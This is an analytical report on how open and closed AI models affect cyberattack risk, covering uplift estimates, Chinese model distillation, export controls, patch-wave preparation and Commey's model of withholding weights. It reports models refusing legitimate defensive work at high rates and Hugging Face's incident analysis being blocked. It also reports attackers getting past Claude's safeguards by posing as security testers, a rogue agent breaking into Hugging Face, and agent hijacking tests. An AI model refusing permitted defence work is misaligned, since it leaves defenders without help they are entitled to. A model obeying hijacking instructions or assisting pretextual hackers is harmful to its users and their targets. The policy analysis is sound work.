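The following numbers are invented, and serve only to show how the alternatives determine the uplift. Suppose that a criminal who uses a certain open model has a 40% chance of breaking into a typical small company. With ready-made tools alone, the chance is 10%. A closed model is slightly better than the open one and gives a 45% chance if its safeguards fail. If they hold, the criminal falls back on the tools. For a criminal who has an account on the closed model, the best alternative to the open model is therefore

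f × 45% + (1 − f) × 10%

where f is the chance that the safeguards fail. If they fail 80% of the time, this comes to 38%. If the developer improves them so that they fail only 20% of the time, it drops to 17%.

| Attacker | With the open model | Best alternative now | Uplift now | Best alternative with better safeguards | Uplift then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal with a closed-model account | 40% | 38% | 2 points | 17% | 23 points |
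| Criminal without one | 40% | 10% | 30 points | 10% | 30 points |
| State team with its own tools | 85% | 82% | 3 points | 82% | 3 points |

At first, the open model adds 2 points for the criminal who has an account with the closed model and 15 times as much for the one who doesn't, although both do equally well with the open model. When the closed model's safeguards improve, the open model adds 23 points for the account holder, even though it hasn't changed.

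This criminal switches to the open model and still succeeds 40% of the time, so the improved safeguards don't protect anyone from them. Without the open model, the same improvement would have cut the criminal's chance of success from 38% to 17%. An open model of similar ability can therefore cancel the benefit of better safeguards on closed models. This is the strongest reason to worry about open models even while many attackers still use Claude.

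The state team's 3-point gain doesn't account for how many targets the team can attack. If the open model also lets it attack 60 targets a year instead of 20, its expected break-ins rise from about 16 a year to 51.

### Is it pointless to hold back closed models?

Uren argued in a June article on the website Lawfare that open models had already made it so. He wrote that expert attackers find them extremely useful and that everyday hacking no longer requires a frontier model. He concluded that strict safeguards and export bans on American models therefore won't achieve much, and that trying to keep dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle". He expects that everyone will eventually be able to run a model as good as Claude Mythos 5 on a desktop computer.

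He had little evidence on open models at the time. He relied partly on tests of Kimi K2.5, which did well on structured security tasks but was worse than the closed models of its day at finding and exploiting flaws. He also wrote that the Ethiopian hacker could easily have done the same with Qwen 3.6, which people can run themselves, but he cited no test of this. Later results support him more strongly. Yu and colleagues showed that a cheap open model can help experienced testers get much further, and by the autumn Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks.

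This supports his claim that open models are useful, but not his claim that withholding closed ones is pointless. Whether withholding them helps depends on the target. For a small company with ordinary defences, the worked example supports him, because the criminal switches to the open model. Another target might be so well protected that neither the open model nor ready-made tools can get in, while the closed model still has a 45% chance when its safeguards fail. Improving the safeguards then cuts the criminal's chance from 36% to 9%, and switching to the open model doesn't raise it again.

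Such targets probably exist, because in AISI's tests OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models could take over a hardened network where Kimi K3.1 Pro failed every time. Holding back the strongest closed models should still protect some well-defended organisations, at least until open models catch up, which has recently taken four to seven months. The desktop computer in Uren's forecast is also some way off, given the hardware the largest open models need.

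### Are Chinese models a serious threat?

Daniel Remler, a former US State Department adviser now at the Center for a New American Security, thinks these models raise the risk of cyberattack. In *Red Lines* (2026), he calls advanced Chinese AI "a serious and growing threat" to US national security. Besides hacking, his case covers military power, censorship and economic dependence. He argues that both direct use by the Chinese state and the worldwide spread of open models endanger the United States.

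Remler wants governments to judge risk in absolute terms, by what a Chinese model can do rather than how far it trails an American one. He argues that a model that can run a hacking campaign on its own is a threat even if a better American model exists. He is right that a lag of a few months doesn't help the victim of an attack. An absolute standard would also capture the gradual build-up that Wallace and colleagues warned about. But it can't measure how many fewer attacks there would be without the Chinese models, since some attackers would use an older open model or a closed one instead.

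On hacking, the evidence supports his milder claim that Chinese models can already contribute meaningfully to attacks. That evidence comes from Yu and colleagues' trial, the government tests, and the logs of state-affiliated hackers using DeepSeek. He also makes the stronger claim that Chinese AI is "powering cyber campaigns against U.S. infrastructure". But in the attacks described earlier, investigators haven't publicly tied a Chinese model to a break-in at an American infrastructure operator, and they haven't named the model behind the suspected Artex breaches of US government systems.

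Remler also reports that agents built on DeepSeek are 12 times more likely than those built on American models to follow malicious instructions. That figure comes from a US government test of whether outsiders could hijack an agent while it was working for someone else. It is a good reason for a company to be careful about using DeepSeek, but it doesn't measure how much DeepSeek helps attackers.

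He attributes the most significant risks to China's political system. That makes sense for censorship and for the state's access to unreleased models, but it explains much less about open models and crime, because a ransomware gang gets the same help from published weights whichever country they came from. How much a model adds to what the gang could already do depends on how good the model is and what else the gang could have used.

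## What would lower the risk?

A remedy lowers the risk only if it takes away something that attackers can't easily replace, or makes it less useful to them. Governments and companies have proposed stopping Chinese laboratories from copying American models, requiring safeguards before anyone publishes weights, and helping defenders repair their systems before attackers get stronger models. If most attacks would still happen even with a remedy that worked perfectly, the factor it targets in Elbaz's argument contributes little to the risk.

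### Stopping the copying

In their September advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI recommended that American AI companies get better at spotting customers who collect answers in bulk, and share what they find with each other, cloud companies and resellers. They also recommended that the companies subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers, so that the answers are less useful as training data. This last measure could hurt innocent customers, because an AI company that wrongly suspected a software firm of copying would give it worse code without telling it.

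CNAS explains that each company sees only its own part of a copying campaign, and that sharing information is difficult. Cloud companies promise customers not to pass their questions and the model's answers to its developer. Companies also worry about antitrust law and the Stored Communications Act, which limits what they can disclose about customers. CNAS wants the government to confirm that companies may exchange technical signs of copying. They could compare hashes, short codes that show when two companies have received the same suspicious request without revealing it.

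Uren doubts that any of this will end the copying, because the copying is a by-product of a much larger grey market. American companies don't serve customers in mainland China, so students, professors, programmers and hobbyists there buy access from resellers, at as much as 70 to 90% below official prices. Some resellers also sell records of their customers' questions and the models' answers, so a laboratory can train on Claude's answers without querying Claude itself.

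The government could punish the resellers or the laboratories. The usual tool is the Entity List, a US trade blacklist, and CNAS recommends adding resellers to it. But the Commerce Department doesn't currently treat running a model for a foreign customer as an export it controls, so American companies might still be free to serve a blacklisted reseller. CNAS therefore also proposes an emergency presidential order banning such services, followed by full financial sanctions on Chinese developers that kept copying. Uren thinks action against named companies is more promising than the other measures, but he doubts Washington will take it. In June the administration held back from blacklisting more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, because it didn't want to raise tensions with Beijing.

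Washington briefly restricted the models themselves. Forlini reports that it imposed the June export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that someone had got around Fable's safeguards on hacking tasks. Uren says the controls probably would have prevented copying, but only because they effectively stopped everyone from using the models. An earlier attempt to control hacking tools through export law also went badly. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among dozens of countries, added intrusion software to its list. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) describes how the rules hindered routine work such as sharing details of flaws across borders. After researchers and large software companies protested, the United States declined to apply the rules as written, and negotiators narrowed them.

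Abilities probably can be copied, but most of the risk would remain if all copying of American closed models stopped tomorrow. Chinese laboratories would still have the models they have already trained, and Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 would be as good at hacking as they are now. CNAS points out that the laboratories can also distill from one another. They could train on American open-weight models such as gpt-oss without using false accounts. Above all, they could keep using reinforcement learning to teach their models to hack. Their next models might arrive later or cost more, though nobody outside the laboratories can say by how much.

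Limits on chip sales to China affect more of a laboratory's work than measures against copying do, because it needs computing power for its own reinforcement learning as well as for training on another model's answers. But the United States has loosened some of these limits. Commey notes in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) that since January it has considered sales of chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200 to approved Chinese buyers case by case, instead of presuming refusal. Chip controls may slow the training of the next model, but they can't stop a laboratory from publishing one it has finished.

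### Requiring safeguards before release

A developer can remove dangerous material from the training data, test the model for misuse, or delay publication. Moonshot tried removing hacking material from K3.1 Pro's later training, and by its own figures the model kept most of its new skill. Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI tested it by training it for misuse. Such a test lowers the risk only if the developer is willing to keep the model private after a bad result, which no Chinese or American federal law requires.

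The delay between announcing a model and publishing its weights has varied widely. According to Commey, OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2, an early language model, 264 days after announcing it in 2019. Meta's Llama 3.1, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss came out the day they were announced. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights after eleven days, but anyone could use the model through Moonshot's service in the meantime, so defenders got no head start.

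Governments could agree on common rules so that one country's restraint doesn't send users to another country's models. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* proposes that China ban AI systems that improve themselves. In exchange, the United States would stop trying to hold back Chinese AI and give up its chip controls, letting China buy chips on equal terms. LawAI accepts that Chinese systems could then catch up or even take the lead. The deal targets the pace of AI development, so it would affect the hacking ability of published models only indirectly.

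A treaty against publishing dangerous weights would address the problem more directly, but the American and Chinese governments both currently promote open models. The American AI Action Plan of July 2025 supports them, and China's plan from the same year calls for cross-border open-source communities. To agree to a treaty, each government would have to decide that the security risk outweighs the influence it gains when other countries build on its models.

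None of these measures can recall a model once people have downloaded it, because their copies work without any contact with the developer. Even if a strict rule were adopted in 2027, attackers could still download a model at least as capable as K3.1 Pro.

That still leaves a lot to prevent, because open models have been improving so quickly that next year's could be far more dangerous than this year's. How much a rule from Beijing would help depends on which safeguard it requires. Requiring every open model to refuse hacking tasks would mainly stop people who rent the model from a host, since they can't undo the refusals. Requiring developers to hold back any model above a certain level of hacking ability would affect every attacker who had no other way to get such a model. So the lack of enforced guardrails abroad matters less than the decision to publish the weights of a model that is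 very good at hacking.

### Preparing defenders

Fixing software flaws helps against every attacker, whether they use a copied, open, closed or stolen model. Open models lag behind closed ones, which gives defenders some time to make the fixes. If a closed model finds a flaw in April and everyone installs the fix by August, attackers can no longer exploit that flaw when an open model becomes good enough to find it in September.

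AI companies have used early access to create this kind of window. On 7 April, Anthropic gave 11 large technology companies and more than 40 other organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, according to Nexairi Mentis. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled "Vulnerability Patch Wave"* reports that software makers could use the model to find and fix flaws in their products while the public had no access.

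These discoveries produce many updates. On 1 May Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told organisations to get ready for them in *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’*. He blamed "technical debt", the problems that build up when companies put short-term gains ahead of solid products. The NCSC recommends installing updates automatically wherever possible, including on devices with built-in computers, according to SQ Magazine's *NCSC Warns UK to Prepare for AI-Driven Patch Wave*.

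In July, the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse to collect flaws found by AI, check them and pass them to the people who can fix them. Commey points out that the announcement gave no figures on how quickly flaws are fixed or how much harm this prevents. Without such figures, it is hard to tell how well defenders are using the time they have.

The heads of six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States gave similar advice in June. NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) warns that AI will transform attack and defence within months, not years, and asks business leaders to:

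1. connect fewer systems to the internet and limit access to them
2. install security updates faster
3. replace old systems that no longer get updates
4. tighten control over who can log in to important systems
5. plan and rehearse their response to a break-in

The agencies themselves say that none of this is new. They also urge organisations to use AI to defend themselves. Chris Krebs, who ran CISA during President Trump's first term, was more specific about the last item on the list. He told Axios in *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) that security chiefs should be able to say whether they could spot an AI inside their network and shut it down fast.

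The NCSC's warnings became more urgent in late 2026. In November, the NCSC predicted AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years (*Cyber chief*). On 1 December, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest cyber range, and the same day the NCSC told organisations to expose less to the internet and install fixes within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. The NCSC also said any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date (fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*).

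AISI's range lacked some good defences, so its result doesn't show that they no longer help. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that AISI had switched off a set of Windows protections for technical reasons, and that the machines had no security updates from September or later. Nobody was monitoring the network either. On the same range, the best open model failed every time. A company that follows the agencies' advice should therefore be considerably safer from open models for now, even if it can't count on stopping the strongest closed ones.

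Project Glasswing reached about fifty organisations, but millions depend on the software that those organisations repair, and many won't install the repairs quickly. A published repair can put slow users in more danger, because attackers can work backwards from it to find the flaw, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox. A hospital that takes three months to update its machines could be worse off during those months than if nobody had found the flaw.

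### When safeguards block defenders

In July, Hugging Face staff used AI to go through a log of more than 17,000 events and work out what an AI agent had done inside the company's systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says they first tried frontier models through commercial services. The services blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands, and their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. This also kept the attacker's data, and the passwords and keys mentioned in it, inside the company.

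Hugging Face reports that its monitoring system raised the alarm about the break-in and that GLM-5.2 did the analysis afterwards. Other accounts have given the model too much credit. Sherman (2026), for example, writes in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that the company used it to detect the break-in as well as to respond. Commey notes that nobody has compared GLM-5.2 with other models on the same log, so its contribution is unknown.

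Such refusals aren't unusual. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 real requests from an American college competition in which students defend networks. Models were 2.72 times as likely to refuse a request that contained words associated with attacks as one that meant the same thing in neutral words. They refused 43.8% of requests for help making systems more secure and 34.3% of requests to analyse malicious software. Telling the models that the user had permission made them refuse more often.

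Those figures may be out of date. Telkom University's *AI Safety Regulations in the U.S. Could Give Hackers an Edge* (2026) reports that one of the researchers has noticed even tighter restrictions at later competitions, but the team hasn't repeated the test. Developers also have reason not to let their models accept every claim of permission, since the attackers behind the September 2025 espionage campaign got Claude's help by posing as security testers.

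Critics of restriction conclude that safeguards hinder defenders rather than attackers. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, told Soni and Singh, in *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*, that limiting defenders while attackers can still get capable models "creates an asymmetric disadvantage". CEPA's *Cybersecurity* argues that restrictions will at best delay determined hackers. Sherman makes a similar case against proposals to keep Chinese models out of the United States, writing that Hugging Face could not have used GLM-5.2 if such a ban had been in force in July.

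He is right that a ban would bind American companies but not foreign attackers, who would keep their copies. But he goes too far in saying it would have left Hugging Face unable to defend its own networks. The company could have tried an American open-weight model, which might have been good enough to read a log.

People who favour restriction reply that providers should check who is asking. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme after the incident. WWT's *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary* reports that this programme and a similar one at Anthropic make the models refuse less when approved defenders do authorised work. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, told Soni and Singh that American companies should "rethink the architecture of access rather than abandon safety". The IT company Claranet (2026) also wants controlled access for trusted defenders,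 and says that providers can't rely on what users claim about their intentions.

Supporters of restriction can also point to the attack itself. OpenAI's *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident* says the company had reduced the refusals of the models involved for a test. The incident therefore illustrates what a strong model can do with weaker safeguards, as well as how safeguards can hinder a defender. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised other companies to choose and check a model they can run themselves before they need it.

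Vetted access would have solved most of Hugging Face's problem if the company had joined a programme beforehand, but staff would still have been sending the log, with its stolen passwords, to another company. Small firms may also never apply or not get approval in time. Commey suggests that hospitals, power companies and similar organisations could keep a vetted model on their own machines without anyone publishing its weights. They could also arrange an emergency mode with an AI company in advance, with separate workspaces and tamper-proof records. Both ideas would give defenders what they need without giving it to everyone, but someone would have to decide who counts as a defender.

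### Who does withholding delay?

Commey turned this dispute into a mathematical model. A laboratory has a finished AI model that is useful for both attack and defence, and it can choose one of four policies:

- offer the model only through a controlled service
- give it to selected defenders first and publish the weights later
- publish the weights at once with safeguards
- publish them at once with almost none

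The choice affects three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as states and organised gangs, can steal a model, copy one or find a foreign alternative. Opportunistic attackers use whatever is easy to get. The third group is defenders, the many organisations and software maintainers who would use the model for protection.

Commey makes several simplifying assumptions. The laboratory sticks to the policy it announces. While it withholds the model, each group has a constant chance of finding a substitute, regardless of when the others find theirs. A substitute is either good enough or useless. Sophisticated adversaries can remove any safeguards from published weights. Society's welfare is the benefits minus the harms, with later years counting for less. Publishing also lowers welfare by a one-time amount because nobody can take the weights back.

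If λ is the rate at which a group finds substitutes, its average wait is 1/λ years, and its chance of having one after t years is

1 − e^(−λt)

Publishing the weights gives everyone the model at once. It therefore adds only what the group would still have lacked at that time:

added ability = usefulness of the model × e^(−λt)

With Commey's example rates, and a model that is equally useful to everyone (usefulness = 1), the results after one year are:

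| Group | Average wait for a substitute | Chance of having one after a year | What publication adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 1.05 years | 61% | 0.39 |
| Defenders | 1.43 years | 50% | 0.50 |
| Opportunistic attackers | Practically forever | About 0% | About 1 |

Withholding gives sophisticated adversaries an advantage over defenders whenever they find substitutes faster, as they do here. This supports Olejnik's complaint. But the table also shows that publication adds most to opportunistic attackers, who have no other way to get such a model. Leaving aside the other benefits of openness, such as privacy and lower cost, withholding is better over the chosen period if

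harm from both groups of attackers + cost of being unable to recall the weights > protection from defenders

where each group's contribution is its added ability multiplied by the harm or protection it gets from each unit.

If a unit of ability does as much harm with sophisticated adversaries as it prevents with defenders, publication has a net benefit of 0.50 − 0.39 = 0.11 before counting opportunistic attackers. If opportunistic attackers do more than about 11% as much harm per unit as sophisticated adversaries, withholding is better, even if being unable to recall a published model adds no harm. These harm weights are invented, but they show how much the result depends on the least skilled attackers, even though the public argument is mostly about states.

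In a simplified version of the model, the case for publishing an AI system rather than withholding it grows as sophisticated adversaries get faster at finding substitutes, and above a certain speed publishing can become the better choice. Commey shows that this threshold doesn't always exist, because withholding is better at any speed if opportunistic misuse is bad enough, and publishing is better at any speed if openness has large enough benefits. Publishing also looks better if extra defenders cover software that nobody else was checking. It looks worse if the AI system is much more useful for attack than for defence, or if defenders already find substitutes faster than adversaries do.

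Giving defenders the model first helps only if they put protections in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders do this at rate μ and the head start lasts τ years, the chance that it works is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where λ is the sophisticated adversaries' rate. Commey sets μ at 2.5, which means that defenders take about five months on average. The formula then gives these chances for delays of the same length as some real ones:

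| Delay before public release | Model with a delay of that length | Chance that the head start works |
|---|---|---|
| 11 days | Kimi K3 | 7% |
| 69 days | GLM-5.3 (at most) | 35% |
| 264 days | GPT-2 | 66% |
| No public release | – | 72% |

These chances assume that only defenders had access during the delay, which wasn't true of Kimi K3. Even if a laboratory never publishes, the chance can't exceed 72%, because adversaries may find a substitute first. If they take five and a half months on average to find one, the midpoint of AISI's four-to-seven-month lag, that limit falls to 53%. Commey warns against treating the lag as the time adversaries need, since some could steal a model sooner and others would need longer to get the hardware.

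With Commey's example values, the best policy is to give defenders a head start of 1.72 years, and publishing at once with safeguards is a close second. Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of values. Publishing with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, a head start for defenders in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and publishing with almost no safeguards in 6.8%. These percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they aren't probabilities. Controlled access was best in 7.7% of combinations with narrower ranges and in 32.3% with wider ones. None of the values comes from measurements of real attackers or defenders.

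The assumption that each group finds its substitute independently fits Chinese open models worst. When Moonshot publishes a new Kimi model, adversaries and defenders can download it on the same day, so the outcome depends on who can put it to use sooner. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3. A state agency can probably arrange that within days, while a small hospital would have to rent the model from a hosting company, if its managers and the law allow it to use a Chinese model.
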